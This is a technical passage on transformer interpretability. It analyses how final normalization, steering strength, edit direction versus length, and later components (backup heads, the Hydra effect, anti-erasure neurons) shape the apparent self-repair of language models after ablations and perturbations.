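After an ablation, the final normalization can make the lost contribution look smaller than it is. Suppose the residual stream at the end of the network has length 10, and one attention head contributed a vector of length 3 at right angles to everything else. The rest of the stream then has length √91, or about 9.54. In the clean run, the rest adds 20 to the correct token's logit and the head adds 1, for a total of 21.

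Suppose the experimenter removes the head's output and all later layers write what they wrote before. The stream is shorter, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number. This makes the rest of the stream 10/9.54, or about 1.048, times as large, and its contribution rises from 20 logits to 20.97. The logit therefore falls by 0.03 instead of 1. An experimenter who expected a loss of 1 might conclude that the model had repaired 97 percent of the damage, even though no later layer changed its output.

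If a component is at right angles to the rest of the stream, rescaling regains about Lε²/2 logits, where L is the logit contributed by the rest and ε is the component's share of the stream's length, here 0.3. This amount depends mainly on L, not on how useful the component was. If the rest contributed −20 to the token's logit, rescaling would increase the loss from 1 to 1.97 logits.

The apparent repair is much smaller when measured as the gap between two tokens. Suppose the rest of the stream gives a rival token 18 logits and the head gives it none. The correct token then leads by 3 in the clean run. After the ablation, the logits are 20.97 and 18.87, a lead of 2.10. The ablation removed one logit of the lead, and rescaling restored only 0.10 of it. Since probabilities depend only on differences between logits, the smaller figure better describes the effect on the model's prediction.

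The effect of normalization also depends on the direction of the removed component. If it pointed the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it would only shorten the stream, and normalization would restore the output completely. If it pointed the opposite way, removing it would lengthen the stream, and normalization would then weaken everything else. Both cases seem to be common. In Llama 3.1 70B, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that most layers in the first half, after the earliest ones, write against the existing stream, and that layers in the second half mostly reinforce it. Removing a late layer should therefore tend to boost what remains, and removing one of the opposing early layers should tend to weaken it.

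In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much the rescaling matters in GPT-2 Small. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in two ways, holding the other components' outputs fixed. One estimate kept the final LayerNorm's scale at its clean value, and the other recomputed the scale after removing the head's output. Over 1,000 sequences, the estimates differed on average by 49 percent of the typical size of the recomputed effect. The effect of rescaling is therefore substantial, though a comparison based on differences between logits might have given a smaller figure.

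### Why very large injections dominate

Normalization also limits how much later layers can counteract an injected vector. In a pre-norm model, every block receives an input of fixed length, apart from the gains, however strong the edit is. A block with a bounded input has a bounded output, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues used this to prove that the total that later layers add in the steered run stays below a fixed bound. But the injected vector αv passes along the skip connections, and its length grows in proportion to α.

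At a high enough strength, αv therefore outweighs everything else in the final stream. The last normalization keeps only the direction of the sum, so the logits approach

Norm(±v)Wᵀ,

where W is the unembedding matrix and the sign is that of α. These are the logits the model would produce if the final stream contained only the steering vector. The proof requires the experimenter to steer every token position. In a LayerNorm model, the vector must also not consist of the same number in every coordinate.

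Suppose the residual stream has length 10 at the point of the edit, and all later layers together can add at most 90. An injection of 1,000 is then at least ten times as large as everything else combined, even if every later layer writes directly against it. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for moderate strengths, and later layers in the same model could completely cancel an injection of 50.

The experiments fit the large-strength prediction. At a strength of 200, steering toward "depression" put words such as "sadness" and "despair" among the most likely next tokens. The prediction error on ordinary text also levelled off at large strengths, as expected once the output no longer depends on the prompt.

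The bound also means that the share of an injection that later layers can cancel must fall toward zero as the injection gets stronger. Any pre-norm network that opposes weak edits would therefore eventually fail to cancel strong ones, so a test that finds weak edits vanishing and strong ones persisting does not by itself show a repair mechanism with limited capacity. This argument fails in a post-norm model, because the next normalization reduces even a very large injection to the ordinary length of the stream.

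### A steering vector that failed at one layer

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports a case in which a single normalization layer seems to have limited a steering vector. The experimenters used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each at a single layer, and tested the model with each one on six mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 14.3 without a vector, 35.5 with a vector at layer 22, and 38.2 with one at layer 25, but only about 21 with one at layer 23 or 24.

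To find the cause, the researchers trained more vectors at successive points between the MLPs of layers 24 and 25. A vector added just after layer 25's input normalization performed about as well as the one at layer 25. They concluded that this normalization step limits the effect of vectors added before it.

The Jacobian suggests that this could happen if the vector was nearly parallel to the stream or lay along coordinates with small gains. But something else must have gone wrong, because a vector that normalization merely hid from layer 25 would still have reached layer 26 through the skip connection. There it would have acted like a vector added at layer 25, so training could have found the vector it learned for layer 25 and reached the same score. Perhaps layer 25 received the vector and reacted harmfully, or perhaps training got stuck.

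Training did lead to a different direction at layer 25. The shift produced by the layer-24 vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with layer 25's own vector, the lowest for any pair of neighbouring layers in the model. Vectors from layers 0 to 22 work well even though their effects also pass through layer 25's normalization, after other layers have reshaped them, so that normalization is not a general barrier.

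The gap also depends partly on how the model chose its words. The scores above come from random sampling. When the model always picked its most likely token, the layer-24 vector scored 33.4 and the layer-25 vector 40.8, which narrowed the gap from 17 points to 7. The case is good evidence that a normalization step can interfere with steering, but it doesn't show that the step made the vector fade.

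### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Removing normalization is another way to find out what it contributes. Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed average, which makes the layer a linear operation. Replacing them all at once ruined the models, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model briefly after each step. This took 300 to 800 training steps in total, depending on model size. On a filtered text collection, the finished models' prediction error was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model with LayerNorm.

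In these models, removing a component can't rescale the rest. The two estimates of a head's direct effect agreed exactly, whereas in the original GPT-2 Small they differed by 49 percent. They still differed by 58 percent in a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm, so the training alone did not remove the difference.

Experiments on the retrained models also confirmed that some neurons work entirely through normalization. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which write long vectors that raise or lower all logits almost equally. This wouldn't affect the probabilities by itself, but it lengthens the stream, so the final LayerNorm shrinks what the rest of the stream contributes to the logits and makes the prediction less certain. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages noticeably changed the original model's prediction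 error, but had no effect on the error of the model without LayerNorm. By the same mechanism, a long injected vector can matter even if no later block reads its direction, because it weakens everything else the blocks read.

Other non-linear steps matter too. Attribution patching uses derivatives to predict the effect of swapping activations between two prompts. On 480 test prompts, its predictions were no better without LayerNorm. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused many of the errors, because its derivative is zero along the direction of the residual stream. The errors that remain without LayerNorm must come from other parts of the network, such as the MLPs or the softmax inside the attention heads.

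These experiments show that GPT-2 can model language without normalization, and that removing it eliminates the rescaling of direct effects, but none of them tests self-repair directly. A direct test would require ablating components in these models and measuring how later layers respond. Any recovery could not come from rescaling.

If recovery were weaker, though, the cause could be something other than the missing normalization, because retraining also changed the models in other ways. For example, the first token's stream was no longer unusually long, and the models became overconfident. The control model with LayerNorm would help to separate out the effects of extra training, but not the effects of the network's adjustments to working without normalization. A frozen-scale run avoids this problem because it keeps the original weights and fixes only the scales.

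## Do changes of strength along one axis fade differently from changes of direction?

Normalization removes a change in the stream's length from the next block's input but preserves a change in its direction. Different kinds of edits might therefore fade at different rates even if no layer corrects them. Testing this requires comparing edits of the same size, which equal coefficients don't guarantee.

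Let h be the state, u a vector of length 1 along the axis of interest, and v a vector of length 1 at right angles to h. Four edits are common:

- Scaling the whole state gives gh. The deviation has length |g − 1||h|.
- A single-axis gain gives h + (g − 1)(u · h)u. The deviation has length |g − 1||u · h|.
- Adding a vector gives h + αu. The deviation has length |α|.
- A norm-preserving rotation gives |h|(cos θ · h/|h| + sin θ · v). The deviation has length 2|h| sin(θ/2).

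Suppose an experimenter triples the component along u in a stream of length 20. If the component was 2, it becomes 6, and the state changes by 4, or 20 percent of its length. If it was 0.1, it becomes 0.3, and the state changes by 0.2, or 1 percent. An experimenter who found no trace of the smaller change ten layers later might conclude that the model had corrected it, although it was only a twentieth the size of the other. Adding 4u instead would change the state by 4 in both cases.

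A gain also preserves the sign of the component. Where the component is negative, a gain of 3 pushes the state further in the negative direction, while adding 4u pushes it in the positive direction. If an experimenter averages the deviations over many prompts before measuring their length, the positive and negative changes produced by a gain can cancel, making the measured length close to zero.

For a single token, though, the two edits are interchangeable. Multiplying the component along u by g is the same as adding αu with α = (g − 1)(u · h), so tripling a component of 2 is the same as adding 4u. The later layers receive the same state either way, so they process it the same way. If a gain and an addition along the same axis fade differently, the difference must come from how the size of each edit varies across tokens and prompts.

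Scaling the whole state changes only its length at first, but the scaled state also differs in direction from the clean one once the next block adds its output. Suppose a clean state of (10, 0) is scaled to (15, 0). The next pre-norm block receives the same normalized input in both runs and adds, say, (0, 5) in both. The clean state becomes (10, 5) and the perturbed one (15, 5), which point about 8° apart. The deviation still has length 5, but from the second block onward it also changes the normalized input that blocks receive.

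### Scaling and rotating by the same distance

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared scaling with rotation at equal distances. They chose a distance δ and either scaled the state by 1 ± δ/|h| or rotated it toward a random perpendicular direction by the angle

θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2|h|²)).

For a state of length 20 and a δ of 5, this means scaling it by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotating it by about 14°. They edited every token position in each of layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model with LayerNorm. They measured how much the prediction loss rose on 281 Wikipedia sentences, and repeated the comparison in the larger Pythia-1.4B.

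| δ | Loss increase from scaling, 410M | Loss increase from rotation, 410M | Ratio, 410M | Ratio, 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 | not reported |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 | 56.8 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 | not reported |

Rotation did more damage at every distance. The ratio falls for large edits mainly because the damage from rotation levels off. The clean loss was 4.1, so an increase of 7.7 brings it to 11.8, slightly worse than a uniform guess over Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

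The deviations also grew at different rates, though neither kind faded in absolute terms. With a δ of 5, the deviation caused by rotation reached a length of 123.8 at the last layer, 24.8 times the length of a single edit. The deviation caused by scaling reached 38.9, or 7.8 times the length of a single edit.

These factors overstate how much the layers amplified each edit, because eight edits contributed to the deviation. If the sign of the scaling was random at each layer, eight edits of length 5 would add up to about 11 on average without any response from the network. The measured deviation at layer 15 was only slightly larger, at 12.7. Eight rotations of the same length in independent directions would add up to about 14, but the measured deviation was 35.9. The layers in this range therefore seem to have added much more to the deviation from rotation than to the deviation from scaling,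 where they added little.

After the last edit, the difference almost disappeared. Between layers 15 and 23, the deviation caused by rotation grew 3.4-fold and the deviation caused by scaling grew 3.1-fold. The example of the scaled state would suggest this result, because a change of length becomes a change of direction as soon as later layers write new content.

To know whether either deviation gained or lost influence, we would have to compare its growth with the stream's. Vardhan and Teja give typical stream lengths of 15 to 25 for the edited layers. If the stream had length 25 at layer 15, its length at the last layer would have to exceed 77 for the deviation from scaling to become a smaller share of it, and 86 for the deviation from rotation to do so. At the growth rate that Dhor and Chen found in GPT-2 small, the stream would reach only about 58, and both deviations would have become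 a larger share of it. Pythia's stream may grow faster, however, and a plot of relative length could then show both deviations fading while their absolute length tripled.

Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that the edits no longer match in size after the edited layers, and that this partly explains the gap in loss. At the output, the rotated states were further from the clean ones than the scaled states were. Matching the edits at the start therefore allows us to compare how they propagate, but it does not show that a rotation is more harmful than a scaling that is the same size at the output.

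The ranking also depends on the task and the model. Pythia-410M scored 89.5 percent on a test of subject–verb agreement in clean runs. Scaling with a δ of 5 lowered its accuracy to 69.1 percent, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9 percent. In TinyLlama-1.1B, scaling raised the loss about five times as much as rotation at a δ of 2. Vardhan and Teja suspect this is because TinyLlama uses RMSNorm, but RMSNorm removes a change of length just as LayerNorm does. A simpler possibility is that the stream vectors in TinyLlama's edited layers are short. If a vector has length 2, scaling it down by a distance of 2 erases it, while rotating it over the same distance turns it by 60° and leaves half of its length along the original direction. Measuring the lengths of TinyLlama's stream vectors would show whether this happened.

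### Parallel and perpendicular parts of a layer's output

He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split the layers' own outputs in the same way. The parallel part of an output lies along the incoming state and changes only its length, while the perpendicular part changes its direction. They multiplied one part by a constant in all layers of Qwen3-1.7B and measured perplexity, the exponential of the prediction loss.

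Removing the perpendicular part of the attention outputs raised perplexity by tens of thousands of points, and removing that part of the MLP outputs raised perplexity by millions. Changing the parallel part of the attention outputs did far less harm. The MLPs were more sensitive to changes in the parallel part, and perplexity rose quickly when its factor went below 0 or above 1.

Scaling the parallel and perpendicular parts of a layer's output by the same factor again produces edits of different sizes. If the parallel part has length 1 and the perpendicular part has length 3, removing the perpendicular part is three times as large an edit. The gap in perplexity is probably too wide for edit size alone to explain, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of it is due to direction.

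In one comparison from the same paper, a larger edit seems to have caused less harm. He and colleagues also edited the mixture of value vectors inside attention, before the output projection. They removed the part of the other tokens' contributions that lay along the current token's own value vector, and left the token's contribution to itself alone. In Qwen3-0.6B, this changed the attention output by 49 percent of its length, compared with 25 percent for removing the parallel part of the output directly. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average score on seven benchmarks was 73.4 without either edit, 73.3 with the edit inside attention, and 70.7 with the direct removal. This fits the idea that the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, but it is only suggestive because the lengths and scores come from models of different sizes.

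They found a similar pattern in errors that nobody had injected. Compressing a model changes each layer's output slightly. Across four compression settings for Qwen3-4B, ranking the settings by the perpendicular part of the error matched their order of quality, and ranking them by the parallel part did not. But the perpendicular part makes up nearly all of the error and has a correlation above 0.97 with it, so ranking by the total length of the error might have worked equally well.

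None of these tests followed a deviation through the layers. A change to the parallel part may do little harm because the model hardly uses that part, even if the change reaches the output without fading.

### Angle and length in steering

Adding a steering vector usually changes both the angle and the length of a state. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They call the cosine between a state and the steering direction the concept score. If a state has length r and concept score c, an experimenter who wants to reach a score of γ by addition needs the coefficient

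α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c).

The α needed to reach a given score therefore depends on the token. To reach a score of 0.5, a state of length 20 that starts at 0.1 needs an α of 9.5. A state of the same length that starts at 0.3 needs only 5.0, and one of length 60 that starts at 0.1 needs 28.5. A fixed α turns some tokens' states much further than others, and where α is too small, the model may appear to have counteracted the edit. The problem is greatest in models whose states vary widely in length. At the steering layer of Gemma 2 9B, the length of the last prompt token's state had a standard deviation of 53 percent of its mean, compared with 6 to 9 percent in the Llama and Qwen models.

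Classifiers trained to recognize truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity worked using only the direction of the state. On one sentiment dataset, a classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was 92.5 percent accurate with the full state and 92.4 percent accurate with the state scaled to length 1. With the length alone, it was 53.4 percent accurate, close to chance.

Length still affected how well the steered models wrote. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two ways of reaching the same concept score at 75 percent of the model's depth. Both leave the state pointing in the same direction, but rotation keeps its length, while addition multiplies it by √(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²), which is about 1.4 for a γ of 0.7 and a small c. At high scores, rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did. Making the rotated state 20 percent longer at a γ of 0.7 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The effect on the steered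 behaviour varied by only about 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths they tried.

They suggest that a longer state has more room for information besides the steered concept. A more specific explanation is that length matters only through the size of the existing state relative to what later layers add to the stream, because normalization removes the state's length from the next block's input. Rotating to a score of 0.7 shrinks the rest of the state to 71 percent of its length, so the later layers' outputs outweigh it sooner, whereas addition leaves the rest intact. If this is right, the longer state should also keep its concept score for more layers, because new content dilutes it more slowly. Measuring the score after each later layer would test this.

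Aparin and Gaintseva also kept the state's length and concept score fixed while turning the rest of the state toward a third direction. Perplexity rose with the angle, which may partly be because a larger angle moves the state further from where it started. But at any given angle, every third direction moves the state the same distance, and random directions still did the least harm, while directions along which states naturally vary a lot did the most. So the state's length, its score along one axis and its distance from the clean state don't fully determine an edit's effect on the output.

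### The mirror test

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested whether such quantities can predict how far a deviation spreads. Their clean runs process a multiple-choice question, and their perturbed runs process a reworded version of it, with no injected vector. The deviation is the difference between the two runs' states at the last token of the prompt. They used 48 rewordings with Gemma 4 31B, a 60-layer model that had answered all the original questions correctly but failed on half of the rewordings.

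At layer 38, let D be the distance between the perturbed and the clean state, and let e be the vector of length 1 that points from the perturbed state to the clean one. Call this the correction axis. Measured from the clean state, the perturbed state lies at −De. The experimenters add an edit of length sD in some direction u, also of length 1. The squared distance to the clean state is then

|−De + sDu|² = D²(1 + s² − 2s(e · u)).

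It depends on u only through e · u, the projection on the correction axis. Now define the mirrored direction

u′ = 2(e · u)e − u,

which keeps the part of u along the axis and reverses everything at right angles to it. Its projection on the axis is 2(e · u) − (e · u) = e · u, the same as before. Its squared length is 4(e · u)² − 4(e · u)² + 1 = 1, also the same. Both edits therefore leave the state equally far from the clean one.

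In two dimensions, let the clean state be the origin, with D = 10, e = (1, 0), u = (0.6, 0.8) and s = 0.5. The original edit, (3, 4), moves the state from (−10, 0) to (−7, 4), and the mirrored edit, (3, −4), moves it to (−7, −4). Both edited states are about 8.06 from the clean state.

If distance and projection were enough to predict what propagates, the two edits would also end up equally far from the clean state some layers later. Hu and colleagues took u from the corrections that other questions would have needed. They then let the model run and measured at layer 45 how much closer each edit had brought the state to the clean one.

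| Model's answer to the reworded question | Source of u | Reduction in distance, original edit | Reduction in distance, mirrored edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Same type of rewording | 2.22 | 3.28 |
| Wrong | Other types | 0.92 | 2.17 |
| Right | Same type of rewording | 1.92 | 3.70 |
| Right | Other types | 0.81 | 2.57 |

The mirrored edits reduced the distance more in every group. With directions from other types of rewording, they reduced it more in 38 of 48 cases, and by 1.5 units more on average over all cases. For comparison, replacing the whole state with the clean one reduced the distance by 11.9 units in the cases where the model had failed. One axis is therefore not enough to predict what propagates, even combined with the length of the edit and the starting distance.

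The mirrored edits did better, which is surprising because the original ones came from real corrections. Perhaps the sideways part of a real correction carries content from the other question, and later layers process and amplify that content but respond less to its reverse. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The extra suppression of the deviation did not restore more correct answers. With directions from the same type of rewording, the original and mirrored edits each restored the correct answer in 5 of 96 trials. With directions from other types, the original edits restored it in 5 of 96 trials and the mirrored edits in 3.

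### Same growth, different answer

In Qwen3-32B, Hu and colleagues held the growth of the deviation fixed and changed only its direction. They split the change in the deviation between layers 52 and 54 into a part along the incoming deviation and a sideways part. The length of the new deviation depends only on the lengths of the incoming deviation and the sideways part, and on the opposing fraction φ over these two layers.

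The experimenters kept all three and swapped in the sideways direction from another rewording of the same question that had the opposite outcome. Replacing a failed rewording's direction with a successful one's restored the correct answer in 33 of 44 cases (75 percent). Random sideways directions, with the same angle of rotation and length of edit, restored it in about 39 percent of trials. In the reverse swap, a failed rewording's direction made the model fail in 34 percent of cases where it had been right, compared with about 1 percent for the random directions. A smaller test on another dataset gave similar results, with the swap fixing 5 of 7 failures.

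These swaps would not change a plot of the deviation's length or of its projection on the incoming deviation. The swap sets the state at layer 54 directly, so it tests what the remaining layers do with a direction, not how the network produces that direction.

The same study compared changes of strength with changes of sideways length, using equal steps that were each a tenth the size of the incoming deviation. In failed rewordings, a sideways step toward the value of a successful one raised the correct answer's lead over the strongest alternative by 0.40 logits, while a step in strength lowered it by 0.04. In successful rewordings, either kind of step toward the value of a failed one lowered the lead by about 0.10. The sideways part mattered more only in the failed rewordings, and only 17 questions met the conditions for the test.

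An edit of fixed length can also have very different effects at different depths. For 72 failed rewordings, the experimenters moved the last token's state the same distance toward its clean value at each of six layers. The correct answer's lead rose by 0.02 logits at layer 40, 0.04 at layer 48, 0.16 at layer 50, 0.27 at layer 52, 0.47 at layer 54 and 0.42 at layer 56. If the stream grows over these layers, the later edits had larger effects even though they were smaller relative to the stream.

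The effect at layer 40 may have been weak because the experimenters edited only the last token. The other tokens still held the states of the reworded question, and later attention heads can copy that content back to the last token. Another test in the same model suggests how quickly this might happen. Hu and colleagues exchanged the last token's state between the two runs at layer 52 and left all other tokens alone. Two layers later, the resulting deviation differed from the natural one by 48 percent of its length. An edit at a single position can therefore seem to fade because the unedited positions keep supplying the old content, even if no mechanism detects an error.

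Direction still had a large effect when length and layer were held fixed. In another test on these 72 cases, moving the state at layer 54 halfway to the clean state restored the correct answer 51 percent of the time. Control changes of the same length restored it in 2.8 percent of trials when made in random directions, and in 1.6 percent when made at right angles to the correction axis.

### A rotation that seemed to fade

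Directional edits can fade too, even though rotated states grew in Pythia. In the experiment from *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* described earlier, a component rotated by more than 90° returned to within about two degrees of its original orientation by the penultimate layer in the seven dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

The recovery was weaker in three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. On a more varied set of prompts, the remaining angle reached 30° in the largest of them, GPT-OSS 120B. Rotating a second subspace, where activations vary less between prompts, gave a similar result, leaving angles of 0.2° to 2.7° in the dense models.

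The Pythia experiment rotated the whole state in random directions at eight layers, whereas this one rotated a component within about four dimensions, once, an eighth of the way through the model. Those dimensions separate one prompt from another, so later layers write heavily into them, and dilution may explain part of the recovery.

In Mistral 7B, the remaining angle was 0.59° at the penultimate layer but 39.5° at the last, which makes complete removal of the edit less likely. The component's sideways part rose from about 1 percent to 82 percent of the part along its original direction. The paper leaves out the last layer on the grounds that the final projection inflates all perturbations. But either some difference must have been left to inflate, or the last layer must have produced a new one in response to what remained elsewhere in the stream.

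The paper also compares rotating a component with halving it, but the two edits differ in size. Rotating a component of length a by 102° moves it by about 1.55a, while halving it moves it by 0.5a. For small edits, the KL divergence, a measure of how much the output distribution has changed, grows roughly with the square of the edit's length. The difference in size alone would therefore make the KL divergence almost ten times as large for rotation as for halving. The measured values were 0.052 for rotation and 0.010 for halving, a ratio of about five. For this component, rotation was no more disruptive than its size would predict.

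The result was different for the rest of the state, which covers more than 99 percent of the dimensions. Shuffling its coordinates and randomly flipping their signs moves it by about 1.41 times its length, while halving it moves it by half its length. By the same rule, shuffling and flipping should have about eight times the effect of halving. It had 60 times the effect, with a divergence of 2.846 compared with 0.047. The rule is only rough for a change this big, but the change of direction probably had a much larger effect than its size alone would explain. Halving nearly the entire state is also close to scaling all of it, and normalization removes most of that scaling from the next block's input.

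A rotation at a later layer can have a strong effect. When the experiment rotated the component at about 70 percent of the model's depth for every generated token, the first token already differed from the clean run in 64 percent of prompts. The paper attributes the contrast with the single early rotation partly to repetition, which gives the network no chance to repair the edit. But repetition can't explain a different first token, because the model produces that token after a single pass. That part of the contrast must come from the later layer, the larger subspace of 12 dimensions or the more open-ended prompts.

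## Do later components really compensate when a component is removed?

Later components often do compensate, but usually only in part, and the term covers several different processes. Sometimes later attention heads perform the removed head's function. In other cases, a component that normally counteracts the head has less output to counteract, or the final normalization rescales what remains.

To measure compensation, researchers compare two effects of a component on a logit. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit through the skip connections, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when an experimenter ablates the component and lets everything after it respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the change in the logit and the change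 in the component's direct effect (DE):

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token. Ablation reduces its direct effect to about zero, so the change in direct effect, ΔDE, is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit rises by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6, which is more than the head contributed. If it falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, because later components that relied on the head now do worse. This effect can cancel out repair, so later components may have responded even when self-repair is zero.

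### Backup heads in GPT-2

The first known example comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer here is "Mary", and on average the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the repeated name's. Three heads, the name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

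The researchers replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages over similar sentences about other people, to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The correct name's lead shrank by only 5 percent, because other heads had started to write that name to the output. Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of them behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name.

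GPT-2 small also has two heads that write against the right name in ordinary runs. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) shows that when earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, one of these heads attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers "love", which leaves more probability for "war". Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of the right name, so the two heads suppress it less. This mechanism differs from that of the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in all the later heads' contributions and attributed 39 percent of the self-repair to the two suppressing heads.

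Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with stronger controls in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the name movers reduced the right name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their clean outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. That is about half of the 1.11 the heads had gained, so other components may have made up part of the difference.

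They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those at similar depths to the name movers that did as much damage when removed. After each removal, they ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance had increased. When they removed the name movers, a backup head outranked another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When they removed the matched sets, the figure was only 40 percent. The backup heads therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any disturbance of that size. Together with the freezing test, this is good evidence of functional repair.

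### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a larger model that was recalling facts. They used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, and 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They removed one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the token the model had originally ranked first.

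For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the leading token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. Without compensation, the drop should be at least as large as the direct effect, since the removal can also disrupt later layers. When the experimenters removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the leading token's logit. They named the effect after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when one was cut off.

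Late MLP layers, which push down the leading token in clean runs, also compensated by pushing it down less when the attention layer that had promoted it was removed. Attention layers did most of the compensating after ablations of early layers, but MLPs did nearly all of it after an ablation at layer 23.

At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The paper also reports that a straight-line fit explains 92 percent of the variation between prompts at layer 23. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how complete.

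### Self-repair on ordinary text

Both of these tasks were narrow, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda used samples of general training text and removed single attention heads from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text. Since a head matters on only a few tokens, they averaged their results over the 2 percent of tokens on which its direct effect was largest.

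Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Even for the same head, self-repair could fall far short of the head's direct effect on one token and exceed it on another. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that were not clearly related to how removing it changed the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

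They split it into three parts:

self-repair = (change in later heads' direct effects) + (change in later MLPs' direct effects) + (LayerNorm term).

They calculated all direct effects with the clean run's normalization scale, so the last term captures the effect of the changed scale. In the example with a self-repair of 0.3, later heads might account for 0.10, MLPs for 0.12 and LayerNorm for 0.08.

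Removing head 10 in layer 11 of Pythia-160M (L11H10) shows the effect of the final LayerNorm alone. The head is in the last layer, and Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so no other head or MLP can respond to its removal. Self-repair still occurred. When the experimenters replaced the head's output with zeros, the correct token's logit even rose in some cases where the head had supported that token. Only the final LayerNorm could have caused this, by rescaling the remaining activations.

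In many layers across the models, LayerNorm offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere the paper describes this as up to 30 percent of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The figure also depends on Rushing and Nanda's choice to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging. If LayerNorm offset 200 percent of the loss on one token and worsened the loss by 200 percent on another, the true average would be zero, but the capped average would be 50 percent. They regard the 30 percent as a rough indication.

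### Neurons that erase less

Much of the MLP response resembles copy suppression. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and a neuron in a later layer reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7, so together they add 0.3. When an experimenter removes the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel and contributes 0. The logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

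To look for such neurons, they removed an attention head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. For each token where that layer repaired the most, they picked the neuron with the largest repair. This neuron had usually pushed against the correct token in the clean run and did so less after the ablation. On more than 40 percent of the tokens examined in Llama 7B, the top neuron, one of 11,008 in the layer, offset at least 10 percent of a head's direct effect.

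These neurons differ from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 percent of tokens. They were also chosen for having the largest changes among several thousand, so their changes were bound to be large. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40 percent of the neurons in the layer changed by small amounts that mostly cancelled out.

"Repair" is a misleading word for anti-erasure. In the example, the head and the neuron together add 0.3 to the logit in the clean run and nothing after the ablation, so their joint contribution is completely lost. The neuron applies the same rule in both runs, cancelling 70 percent of what the head writes. The ablation creates a deviation of −1 along the logit, and the neuron's response of +0.7 attenuates it, giving an opposing fraction of 0.7. A backup head, by contrast, gives the answer support that was missing from the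 clean run.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that already exists in the clean run. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the preference for the right answer. They varied the activation of these core neurons in steps instead of deleting them.

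Each statement had a partner that differed only in being true or false. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to a value v gives it a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 is the clean run, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. If a later component switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat as the dose fell and then jump, whereas it would follow a straight line if the component always responded in proportion to the signal.

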